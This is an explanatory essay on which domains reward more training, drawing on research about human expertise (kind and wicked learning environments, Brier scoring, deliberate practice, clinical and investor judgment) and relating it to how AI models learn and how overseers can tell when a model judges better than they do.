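# Which domains reward more training: evidence from human experts and what it predicts for AI judgment

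## Kind and wicked learning environments

Practice improves people's judgment far more in some fields than in others. Chess players and weather forecasters get better with experience, while psychologists who predict how a patient will fare and investors who pick stocks gain little from it. Researchers who study judgment and decision making explain the difference mainly by how predictable the outcomes are and how good the feedback is. AI systems also learn from cases and feedback, and they have overtaken the best people in some fields, which raises the question of where training improves their judgment most.

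The usual example of experience that teaches the wrong thing is a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells his story from the medical author Lewis Thomas. The physician was known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He thought the appearance of the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt his patients' tongues and then predicted who would fall ill. His predictions were always right because he was carrying the infection from mouth to mouth on his fingers.

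The physician's predictions of typhoid came true because he spread the disease by touching patients' tongues. Since every outcome matched his forecast, his record contained no errors he could learn from, and a thousand more patients would only have made him more confident. To find out whether tongues could help predict typhoid, he would have had to make his forecasts by looking at them without touching them.

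Robin Hogarth, who studied judgment at Pompeu Fabra University, used the story in 2001 to introduce a distinction between kind and wicked learning environments. A learning environment consists of the cases a learner meets and the feedback the learner gets on judgments of them. In a kind environment, the feedback is plentiful and accurate, and it links outcomes to the judgments responsible for them. In a wicked one, it is poor, misleading or missing. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) gives a milder example than typhoid. You smile at an acquaintance, who smiles back, and you conclude that this person likes you. Had you not smiled, you might have got no smile and concluded the opposite. Hogarth traces the idea to his 1978 work with Hillel Einhorn, which showed that some feedback only makes people more confident in a mistaken belief.

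The 2015 paper widened the definition to cover both the setting where people learn and the setting where they apply what they learned, which may not match. For example, a personnel manager might see how scores on a hiring test relate to job performance among past recruits (the learning setting), then use the test to choose among new applicants (the target setting). If the company only ever hired high scorers, the manager can't tell how low scorers would have done, however accurate the performance reviews are. Hogarth and colleagues sort such matches and mismatches into six types. Under the wider definition, an environment is kind if the feedback is good and the cases match those the learner will judge later, apart from random noise. It is wicked if the feedback is missing or misleading, or if the cases differ systematically from the later ones.

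Outcomes in a kind learning environment can still be hard to predict. A fair roulette wheel gives instant, accurate feedback on thousands of near-identical cases, but people get no better at predicting it however long they watch. Hogarth and colleagues acknowledge that with enough noise, people in a kind environment may predict worse than people in some wicked ones.

### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

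Predictability therefore needs a place of its own in the account. In 2009 Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, gave it one. The two psychologists came from opposing camps. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong, Gary Klein on field studies of fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree and found that they mostly did not. Skilled intuition, they concluded, depends on two conditions:

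- **Valid cues.** The environment must contain stable relationships between things a person could in principle observe and what happens next.
- **An adequate opportunity to learn them.** The person needs prolonged practice, with feedback that is rapid and unequivocal.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not describe how. When researchers questioned them about particular incidents, the nurses described a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. They could learn this skill because the cues were real and they had seen enough sick infants to pick them up.

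An environment can have high validity and still have uncertain outcomes. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity game because a skilled player reliably finds the better bets, even though many of those bets lose. People also need practice to learn valid cues. A fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its structural heat shielding presumably obeys physical regularities, but a crew that has never faced such a fire has had no chance to learn them.

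Kahneman and Klein also reject experts' confidence as a guide to their accuracy. Confidence comes largely from how coherent the available information is, and weak information can be very coherent. They recommend looking at the environment and at the expert's history of learning in it. They do not specify how valid the cues must be or how much practice is adequate, and answering those questions requires a way to measure accuracy.

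### Scoring a probability

For judgments in the form of probabilities, the usual measure comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not play by announcing something other than what they believed. In its modern form the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event fails to happen, the same forecast scores 0.64. Saying 0.5 every time earns 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so scores on the original scale are twice as large.)

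Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the lowest average error by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a type of event happens 80 percent of the time and nobody can tell beforehand which ones will happen. A forecaster who says 0.8 each time will average 0.16, while one who rounds up to certainty will average 0.20. No forecast does better than 0.16, so this is the irreducible error, which remains for any judge, however well trained, given the information available.

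Calibration, a narrower quality, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Brier checked it for a series of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, it rained only about half the time, so those forecasts were poorly calibrated. Rain was still more frequent when the forecast probability was higher.

A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing about individual cases. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) imagine two equally common groups, one in which an event happens 90 percent of the time and one in which it happens 10 percent of the time. A forecaster who predicts 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens in half of all cases, and has a Brier score of 0.25. Predicting 0.9 or 0.1 according to the group improves the score to 0.09.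 The example also shows why error is irreducible only relative to the available information. A score of 0.09 is the lowest expected score for someone who knows only the group, but a new test or a better instrument might make a lower one possible.

### What it means for a domain to reward more training

A domain rewards more training if further cases would noticeably reduce a learner's error in the target setting. The setting matters because the typhoid physician would have had a Brier score close to zero on his own ward, and his error would show up only on patients whom nobody had touched.

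A simple piece of bookkeeping helps to keep the possibilities apart. It is an aid to thought, not a published law:

squared error after n cases = irreducible error + error from bad feedback + a learnable part that shrinks with n

"Bad feedback" here means everything that makes an environment wicked, including mismatched cases. The sum might be 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.40/√n, using invented but plausible numbers.

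| Cases (n) | Irreducible | Bad feedback | Learnable part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.154 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.1504 |

The first 9,900 extra cases reduce the error by 0.036, but the next 990,000 reduce it by only 0.0036. Repairing this learner's feedback at 10,000 cases would reduce the error by 0.05, about fourteen times as much as adding those 990,000 cases.

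Theory and experiment give some support to the parts of this breakdown of error. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, notes that in models with a fixed, finite number of dimensions error typically falls as 1/√n or 1/n, so the square root is a reasonable choice, though other rates are possible. Bad labels can produce a floor that more data will not remove. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) names mislabeled examples as a likely cause of such a floor, though its experiments reached one only on toy problems. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the Brier score exactly into miscalibration, information that the forecaster fails to use, and irreducible uncertainty. Their split does not identify the cause of the error, since either bad feedback or too few cases could produce the miscalibration or the unused information. The breakdown used here sorts error by cause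 because anyone deciding whether to pay for more training needs to know the cause.

It is still crude, partly because the bad-feedback term may not stay constant. A learner who acts on a false belief may produce more misleading evidence for it, as the physician did.

If a learner's accuracy has stopped improving, the bookkeeping allows three explanations.

*The limit of predictability.* The learner has extracted what the available information contains. Only new information will help.

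A learner who gets bad feedback has drawn the wrong lesson or learned from the wrong cases. Hogarth and colleagues warn that larger samples might not help where the mismatch is partly systematic. Better feedback might help, and people can sometimes create it. In an experiment that Hogarth and Soyer published in 2011, participants watched the outcomes of a chance process one after another. After watching them, they gave quite accurate answers to problems that people typically get wrong.

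*Too few cases.* On the numbers above, a specialist who has seen 100 patients with a rare disease and sees 21 more over the next decade would cut the error by about 0.0036. A learner who goes from 10,000 cases to a million gains the same amount, which is far too small to notice in a few dozen forecasts. The specialist's curve looks as flat as that of the learner with a million cases, but the specialist has ten times as much left to gain from practice as a learner with 10,000.

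A flat learning curve alone cannot show whether the outcome is unpredictable or the feedback is poor. An error stuck at 0.15 could be entirely irreducible, with perfect feedback, or it could come entirely from bad feedback on a fully predictable outcome. Separating the two requires evidence about the domain: how well any person or model predicts the outcome, where the feedback comes from, and how many cases the learner has actually had.

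### How an AI model learns, and why overseers need to know

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a network of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, it predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the numbers so that the model would have given the actual next fragments a higher probability. In the second stage, the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and the procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Some scores are verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a proof checker, a software test or a recorded outcome. Others are preference feedback, which comes from people or other AI models rating how good an answer looks.

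The text stage has a learning curve much like the one above. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known formula for it, the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers fitted to more than 400 models. In this formula, prediction error equals a fixed floor, plus a term that shrinks as the model grows, plus a term that shrinks as the amount of training text grows. The floor is the unpredictability of writing, and it does not limit how well a model might judge a medical scan or an election. A low error means only that the model predicts well what people write, including their mistakes.

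Scores also tend to level off in reward training. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the score follows an S-shaped curve as computing power increases, and a run that improves faster at first can level off lower than a slower one. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears far beyond the point where most training runs stop. So a curve that is still rising is a poor guide to where the score will level off.

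People responsible for oversight, which means checking whether an AI system's work and conduct are correct and acceptable, can compare the model's judgments with their own as long as they judge at least as well as the model. Once the model has superhuman judgment, meaning that it is more accurate than the best people on the same cases with the same information, the overseer will more often be the one who is wrong when they disagree on a yes-or-no question, and overruling the model will on average make the result worse. Deferring to a model that has learned from bad feedback is no safer, since its errors may look as confident as the physician's diagnoses. Overseers therefore need to know, for each domain and preferably in advance, whether the model has become the better judge or has learned from bad feedback. When the model is the better judge, establishing who was right in a disagreement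 takes a recorded outcome or some other independent check.

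## Measuring whether practice improves accuracy: chess, weather and other successes

Kahneman and Klein's conditions describe where people could learn to judge well. Researchers test whether people did learn by measuring the experience effect, the change in accuracy that comes with more practice or more years of work. This effect is easy to mismeasure, and the most common errors overstate how much experience improves accuracy.

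### How to measure an experience effect

Accuracy has to be measured from outcomes, because a reputation may rest on confidence or eloquence. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars and human behavior but whose predictions bear no relation to what happens. They reserve "expertise" for superior performance that a person can reproduce, since a short run of good results may be luck. Much field research has used a looser standard. Kahneman and Klein explain that researchers in Klein's tradition usually find experts by asking colleagues. If firefighters say that a fire would not have spread as far under a different captain, that captain counts as an expert. This can work where colleagues see the results, as they do at a fire, but colleagues would also have rated the typhoid physician very highly.

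Comparing seniors with juniors introduces another error, because the seniors are the people who stayed. Suppose 100 forecasters start work. Half have an average Brier score of 0.15 and half have 0.25 (lower is better), and none of them improves. Over five years, 10 of the stronger forecasters and 40 of the weaker ones leave. The group's average score improves from 0.20 to 0.17 only because more of the weaker forecasters left.

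| | Forecasters scoring 0.15 | Forecasters scoring 0.25 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 0.20 |
| After five years | 40 | 10 | 0.17 |

Nobody has learned anything, even though the veterans appear to have cut their error by 15 percent. Comparing each veteran with their own first year avoids this mistake, because the same 50 people had an average error of 0.17 then too.

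Larrick and Feiler see a selection problem in the well-known figure of 10,000 hours of practice for mastery. Researchers arrived at it by counting the hours that experts had practiced. People with little aptitude tend to give up early, so the figure is closer to what a gifted person needs than to what an average person would need.

Tracking the same people over time can still mislead. A meteorologist's scores may improve over twenty years because satellites got better, which is a reason to also compare experienced forecasters with newcomers working in the same year. And if people quit after an unlucky first year, those who remain will on average have had a lucky one. Their early scores then overstate their initial skill, which can hide a real improvement.

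The cleanest way to measure whether practice improves accuracy is to train someone from scratch and score every attempt. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) describes a classic case in which a college student practiced repeating back random digits. He began at 7 digits, which is typical, and could repeat 79 after more than 200 hours of practice.

Hambrick and colleagues stress that a person's improvement with practice is separate from the differences in skill between people who have practiced more and less. One chess player might become very strong after 3,000 hours and then lose interest, while another needs 10,000 hours to get almost as far. Both have improved enormously, but the one who practiced more is weaker. Anyone deciding whether to pay for training wants to know how much people improve, but most published numbers on practice measure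 differences between people.

### Chess

Few skills have better records than chess. Competitive players have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which rise when they score better than expected from their opponents' ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76 percent of the points. Masters have ratings of 2200 to 2400, and grandmasters are usually above 2500. Because the scale is relative, a player whose rating rises is gaining on rivals who are also practicing.

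The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Masters quickly thought of a few very good moves without searching through more possibilities than weaker players. Mediocre players often never considered the best move. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a board briefly, then asked them to recall it. Masters remembered more than novices if the position could have come from a real game, but not if the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon estimated that a master recognizes 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. According to Kahneman and Klein, a strong player needs about a decade of serious play to learn that many, which works out to about 14 to 27 new patterns a day.

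The dropout objection applies to any comparison of masters with novices, but the results from the random boards partly address it. If competitive chess had merely weeded out people with poor memories, the masters should also have remembered the random boards better than the novices did.

For the amount of practice, the best-known data come from Argentina. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, gave a questionnaire to 104 players ranging from weak amateurs to grandmasters. The players estimated their weekly hours at each age, alone and with others. Stronger players had practiced more. In a further analysis of the same group, Campitelli and Gobet, in *The Role of Practice in Chess*, put the correlation with rating at 0.42 for practice alone and 0.54 for practice with others, which included tournament games. (A correlation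 of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.)

The fastest chess player reached master level after 3,016 hours of practice and the slowest after 23,608. The average was about 11,000, according to the Chess.com article *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess*.

Campitelli and Gobet also looked up some players' old ratings to follow the same people over time. After three years of serious play, the future masters already had higher ratings than the players who would end up one level below them, although the two groups had put in similar hours. The masters had started younger. Burgoyne and colleagues (2019), who reanalyzed another chess study, likewise found that players who started younger tended to reach higher peak ratings, even after accounting for experience. They found no sign that formal instruction made study more effective.

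When Campitelli and Gobet sorted their players into groups of about ten by hours of practice with others, the groups with more practice had higher average ratings and a narrower spread of ratings. The psychologist Edward Thorndike had argued in 1908 that a narrowing spread points to practice as the main cause of performance, but dropout could also produce it. Players who put in thousands of hours and stay weak have good reason to quit, and if they do, the players left in the most practiced group will have high, similar ratings.

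Experience greatly improves chess skill, but the amount of improvement varies considerably between people. Players need thousands of hours of practice to become masters, but the hours alone don't predict who will become one.

### Weather forecasting and bridge

In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler published a study of how well weather forecasters' probabilities matched the weather. Larrick and Feiler report that when these forecasters gave a 90 percent chance of rain, it rained 90 percent of the time. People who are 90 percent confident in a prediction are typically right only about 70 percent of the time. Brier's forecasters in 1950 were much less well calibrated than Murphy and Winkler's.

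A forecaster could also be well calibrated by quoting the local average chance of rain every day. But in a city where it rains one day in four, a forecaster whose "90 percent" forecasts are right nine times in ten must be able to tell wet days from dry ones.

Larrick and Feiler credit much of weather forecasters' accuracy to daily feedback. Forecasters make a prediction every day, the definition of rain stays the same, and they learn the outcome within 24 hours. A forecaster who says "90 percent" thirty times in a winter should see about 27 wet days. If only 21 are wet, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a well-calibrated forecaster would see 21 or fewer in only about one winter in 500. The forecaster therefore learns within a few months that "90 percent" should have been closer to 70. An analyst who makes three such predictions a year would need a decade to collect the same evidence.

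It is harder to say how much of the improvement since 1950 came from practice, because the two studies covered different people and by 1977 forecasters also had satellites and computer models. Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters do better at routine predictions of temperature and precipitation than at predicting hail, which they have fewer chances to learn from. This gives some support for practice, though hail may simply be less predictable.

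Bridge is a useful check because its players, unlike weather forecasters, don't get better data from satellites. Players commit to winning a certain number of tricks and find out within minutes whether they can. Gideon Keren's 1987 study found that experienced players' probability judgments were close to perfectly calibrated, and later researchers found the same for people who bet on horses. Selection may also partly explain these results, since players and bettors who misjudge their chances keep losing and may give up.

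### Shanteau's two lists

By the early 1990s, cognitive scientists were reporting that experts performed well, and decision researchers were reporting that they performed poorly. In *Competence in experts* (1992), James Shanteau argued that the two groups had been examining different kinds of work. The cognitive scientists had studied static subjects such as physics, while the decision researchers had mainly studied people who judge behavior, such as clinical psychologists. Shanteau sorted occupations by how well experienced people performed in them, then looked for what the tasks in each group had in common.

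| | Experts performed well | Experts performed poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| What they judge | Things, which stay the same | Behavior, which changes |
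| Do experts agree on what they are looking at? | Yes | No |
| Problems | More predictable, repetitive, divisible into parts | Less predictable, unique, hard to divide |
| Feedback | Available | Unavailable |
| Analysis | Objective methods exist, and decision aids are common | Subjective only, and decision aids are rare |
| Attitude to errors | People expect some | People expect few |

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists. Auditors, for example, may judge hard figures such as accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well. Kahneman and Klein think such mixed records are typical, so it is safer to ask about a particular task than about an occupation.

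Shanteau found the features by comparing the lists, so the lists can't also serve as a test of them. With about ten features and only 21 occupations, we can't tell which features matter and which merely accompany the others. The static-versus-changing contrast looks doubtful, since test pilots and weather forecasters both deal with conditions that change by the minute. The two research traditions also applied different standards. One compared professionals with their best colleagues and the other compared them with a statistical formula, and an experienced clinician can be more accurate than every novice but less accurate than the formula. Kahneman and Klein's account keeps the features that concern predictability, amount of experience and feedback.

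### The dispute over deliberate practice

In 1993 Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer asked violin students at a music academy how much they had practiced over the years. By age 20 the best group had averaged more than 10,000 hours, the next group about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. They called this deliberate practice and concluded that such differences could largely account for differences in ultimate performance. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, a replication from 2019, reports a correlation of 0.70 between practice and performance in the violin study, well above the average of 0.48 across studies of music.

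Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested the general claim by pooling 88 studies. They averaged the correlations between accumulated practice and performance, then squared the averages. A squared correlation is the share of the variance in performance between people that practice statistically accounts for. They published corrections in a *Corrigendum* (2018), which changed the shares little.

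| Domain | Correlations pooled in 2014 | People | Share of variance, 2014 | Share, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 2,633 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | 321 | under 1% | 1% |
| All | 157 | 11,135 | 12% | 14% |

In Macnamara and colleagues' 2014 figures, practice explained 24 percent of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 percent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 percent in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. This pattern fits Kahneman and Klein's account. However, Macnamara and colleagues rated how much a situation can change while a person acts, which is only loosely related to whether it contains valid cues.

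The results also depended on how researchers counted hours. Practice explained 20 percent of the variance when researchers interviewed people about their past practice, but only 5 percent when the hours came from a log. Dropout may inflate all these figures. Macnamara and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Sternberg, who suggested that practice may be a proxy for ability because "We stop doing what we do not do well".

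Ericsson objected that most of the pooled hours were not deliberate practice. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) describes the original sense of the term, in which a teacher diagnoses one student's weaknesses and sets exercises, and the student works on these alone, with immediate feedback on repeated attempts. The pooled hours included nursing students' lectures and seminars, as well as team training. For one group of athletes, they also included time spent watching their sport on television, which the state-level athletes did almost twice as much as the international ones.

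Ericsson and Harwell kept only cases in which the performance was reproducible, the practice aimed at improving that performance, and people practiced alone or under individual supervision. Fourteen correlations met these criteria. They averaged 0.54, so practice explained 29 percent of the variance in performance, about double the earlier figure.

They then raised this to 61 percent by correcting for random error, which pulls correlations toward zero. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where 1 means no random error. Ericsson and Harwell assumed 0.6 for remembered practice and 0.8 for performance:

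0.54 / √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.78, and 0.78² = 0.61

Hambrick and colleagues replied that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of remembered practice at 0.7 to 0.8. If reliability is 0.8 for both measures, the share of variance explained by practice drops to 46 percent. Whether practice explains most of the variance in these fourteen cases therefore depends on the reliability assumed.

In their reply, the critics also accused Ericsson of changing his criteria for which studies count. In 2014 he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own that he had previously cited as evidence for deliberate practice. Several of the rejected studies then reappeared in the 2019 reanalysis. Practice under a teacher, supposedly the best kind, predicted performance hardly better than self-directed practice did (0.56 against 0.51, a difference that could easily be chance). The critics have the stronger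 argument on this point, though the complaint about lectures and television is also fair.

*Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, a further response to the critics, points out that Macnamara and Hambrick themselves worked on the 2019 chess reanalysis, in which practice-related variables explained more than half of the variance in peak rating. Burgoyne and colleagues concluded from it that experience is important but that other factors must matter too.

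Both sides accept that training improves people, often enormously. They disagree about how much of the difference between people practice explains, and that share of variance is a poor guide to the experience effect. If every surgeon in a hospital had performed 5,000 operations, practice would explain none of the differences in skill among them, however much each had learned. *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016), an earlier reply to Ericsson, agrees with him that studies that follow people over time are needed.

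One comparison of pianists suggests that such studies would find the gains shrinking as practice accumulates. Ericsson and Harwell report that a group of older experts had practiced alone for an average of 57,739 hours, compared with 17,927 for a group of young experts, but played no better. Much of the older pianists' practice since music school had maintained skills they already had. Aging may also have offset some gains.

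### Why practice explains so little in the professions

The figure for professions rests on seven correlations from computer programming, military flying, soccer refereeing and insurance sales. The average correlation between practice and performance, as reported in 2014, was 0.05, and the reported significance level implies a 95 percent range of very roughly −0.15 to 0.25. That range rules out a relationship as strong as the one in games (0.51), but not one as strong as in education (0.21).

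Some of the studies probably counted hours spent on the wrong activities. The researchers who studied referees said that most of the recorded practice had little to do with making correct calls. Among the insurance sellers, the number of cases handled predicted sales better (0.37) than accumulated deliberate practice did (0.13). The sellers may have learned on the job, or good sellers may attract more cases. No study of a profession met Ericsson and Harwell's criteria.

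Job performance is also hard to score. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019) observe in *Domain General Models of Expertise* that choosing good moves may be a sufficient test of chess skill, but no single task captures the knowledge of both an auto mechanic who specializes in diesel engines and one who specializes in transmissions.

However, random error in the measures can't explain the whole gap. With reliabilities as low as 0.3 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.19, and practice would appear to explain 4 percent of the variance instead of 25 percent. But correcting the professions' correlation of 0.05 on the same assumptions raises it only to 0.13, or less than 2 percent of the variance. If practice matters as much in these professions as it does in games, either the studies measured the wrong things or seven correlations were too few to give a fair picture.

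Poor measurement and poor learning also tend to occur in the same jobs. Researchers can't rank auditors by how much fraud they miss, because nobody has a list of the frauds that went uncaught. Auditors can't learn from those cases for the same reason. If a study of such a job finds that practice explains little of the variance in performance, this could be because the study couldn't detect skill or because the auditors never found out when they were wrong.

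## Where experience adds little: clinical prediction, stock picking and political forecasts

Shanteau's list of experts who perform poorly includes clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. Researchers have since scored thousands of clinicians and investors, and nearly 300 political experts, sometimes following the same people for years. They found small gains from experience in clinical judgment, and little sign of any in picking stocks or forecasting politics years ahead.

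### Clinical judgment

Spengler, White and colleagues (2009), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, pooled 75 studies in which 4,607 clinicians made judgments such as diagnoses, prognoses and treatment choices. Clinicians with more education or clinical experience were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen clinician with more experience would be more accurate than a randomly chosen one with less about 53 percent of the time.

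The effect is small, but many researchers had concluded that there was none. Spengler and colleagues also describe it as a gain in accuracy of almost 13 percent, which sounds larger. That figure appears to come from a standard conversion in which less experienced clinicians get 47 cases in 100 right and more experienced ones get 53, which is about 13 percent more. The effect held across the several other factors they tested.

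Later work barely changed the estimate. *Experience in Clinical Judgment*, a 2014 conference paper, covered newer studies with 6,685 clinicians and found an effect of 0.16, even though training programs had changed. Spengler and a colleague then combined four decades of studies in *A comprehensive meta-reanalysis of the robustness of the experience-accuracy effect* (2015) and found an effect of about 0.15.

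Many of these studies compared trained people with people who had somewhat more training, which could hide a large gain early in training. One of the largest effect sizes in the 2009 meta-analysis, 1.71, came from a study comparing people with no clinical experience to people with a great deal. With an effect that large, a randomly chosen experienced person would be more accurate than a randomly chosen inexperienced one 89 percent of the time. This is only one study, but a learning curve that rises steeply and soon flattens would explain both its large effect and the small differences among trained people.

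Experience may also save time without improving accuracy. Wilcox, Schroeder and Drefs (2023), in *Clinical Reasoning*, review research on how school psychologists diagnose learning problems. Education and experience had little to do with whether the diagnosis was right, but more experienced psychologists reached an accurate diagnosis sooner and considered fewer hypotheses.

Experience also appears to add little to predictions about physical illness. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* includes a study in which radiation oncologists estimated how long their patients would live. They tended to be too optimistic, and their years of experience made no difference. In *The Power of Heuristics in Predicting Fracture Nonunion*, clinicians predicted which broken bones would fail to heal. Their accuracy had no significant correlation with their years of experience, and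 when they revised a prediction after seeing information from the operation, the revision was as likely to reduce accuracy as to improve it. Neither result rules out a gain from experience as small as the one in the meta-analyses.

### Doctors' years in practice

In most studies, older or more experienced doctors do worse on at least some measures of knowledge or quality of care. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 evaluations of how these measures varied with doctors' age or years in practice. In 32 of them, the older or more experienced doctors did worse on every measure. In another 13, they did worse on some measures and no differently on the rest. They did better on every measure in just one.

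| What the researchers measured | Evaluations | Longer-practicing doctors did worse on some or all measures |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 12 | 12 |
| Following standards for diagnosis, screening and prevention | 24 | 15 |
| Following standards for treatment | 19 | 14 |
| Patients' health outcomes | 7 | 4 |

The strongest study of outcomes covered 39,007 patients with heart attacks. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and for the doctor's specialty and caseload, mortality was 0.5 percent higher for every year since the doctor had left medical school, which would add up to about 10 percent over 20 years. The margin of error is wide enough that the true increase could be zero.

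These studies compared doctors of different ages at one moment, so they can't show whether individual doctors got worse. Older doctors had also trained when standard treatments were different. In one survey, doctors under 40 were more likely to know that aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs save lives after a heart attack, and less likely to believe in giving lidocaine as a precaution, which trials had discredited. An older doctor may have learned well from teachers who believed in lidocaine. In the terms used earlier, medical school was the learning setting, and the target setting had since changed. Choudhry and colleagues accept that their results may partly reflect this change, in which case the gap could shrink as doctors trained in evidence-based medicine grow older.

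The table fits this explanation fairly well. Every evaluation of knowledge found a decline, and knowledge goes out of date most directly. Results for patients' outcomes, which depend on much besides knowing the latest recommendation, are more mixed. Choudhry and colleagues also point out that nobody had rigorously tested whether older doctors are better at diagnosis or at handling complicated cases. Most of the 62 evaluations measured whether doctors knew and followed current standards, so they provide little evidence about the kind of judgment that experience is supposed to improve.

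There are signs of an early gain here too. The review describes a study of 454 physicians in which those who had practiced for 6 to 15 years gave more appropriate care than newer or older colleagues. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarizes a study in which emergency physicians with more than a year and a half of experience were less likely to make errors, while age was unrelated to errors.

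### Psychotherapists followed over time

Following the same people over time avoids the problem of comparing generations. In *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) used the records of 170 therapists at a large US university's counseling center, which covered nearly five years per therapist on average and almost 18 at most. The 6,591 patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about symptoms, relationships and daily functioning before each session, so the researchers could measure how much each patient had improved by the end of therapy.

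Patients improved by 0.94 standard deviations on average, about as much as in clinical trials. But the improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations with each further year of a therapist's experience, or roughly one fewer successful case for every 148 patients. The decline remained when the researchers controlled for how distressed the patients were, how many sessions they had, and how much experience the therapist had before the study began. Therapists did get slightly better at keeping patients past the second session.

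Some 39 percent of the therapists had an upward trend, but this doesn't show that all of them improved. Half the therapists in the study had seen no more than 19 patients. With so few, about half of them would show an upward trend by chance even if nobody changed. The study's main statistical model accounts for the small caseloads. If the true trends follow a bell curve, the model implies that about a quarter of the therapists really improved, mostly by tiny amounts.

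Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022) repeated the study in *Does practice really make perfect?*, with 241 therapists and 3,432 patients at a German clinic. They found essentially no link between experience and results. As with the school psychologists, experience may save time, since more experienced therapists seemed to need fewer sessions to get the same result.

A patient's recovery is an indirect measure of a therapist's judgment. In the American data, differences between therapists accounted for only about 1 percent of the variance in how much patients improved, so a therapist could become a much better judge of people and their patients' results might barely change. The therapists could also look up their patients' scores at any time, but nobody required them to use the scores. Another study, at an agency with a more informative feedback system, found signs that therapists can improve.

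Daryl Chow, a psychologist who writes about therapists' training, describes a 2026 study of 45 trainee therapists whose supervisors reviewed recordings of their sessions. The trainees did no better with later clients than with earlier ones, although their clients' distress fell as the trainees gained hours, with an effect of 0.31. Chow thinks they learned how to help a particular client but could not apply what they learned to the next. Some of the fall in distress may also not come from learning, because trainees gain hours while a client's therapy goes on, and clients who stay in therapy tend to get better.

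### Investors

Investment advisers' performance is easier to measure than therapists'. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes a firm that gave him eight years of annual results for 25 wealth advisers, whose bonuses depended on those results. He ranked the advisers in each year and calculated the correlation between their ranks for each of the 28 pairs of years. The average correlation was 0.01. If lasting differences in skill had accounted for a quarter of the variance in results, the average would have been around 0.25, and chance is unlikely to have reduced it to 0.01.

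A correlation near zero means that the advisers did not differ noticeably in skill. It doesn't show that they had none, since 25 equally brilliant advisers would also change rank at random from year to year. To find out whether professionals have any skill, we have to compare them with an alternative that needs none, such as buying every stock in an index.

S&P Dow Jones Indices regularly compares actively managed funds with market indexes. In 2024, 65 percent of active funds that invest in large US companies did worse than the S&P 500, and over 15 years about nine in ten did. Fees explain a good deal of this, because investors beat the index only if the fund's returns exceed it by more than the fund charges.

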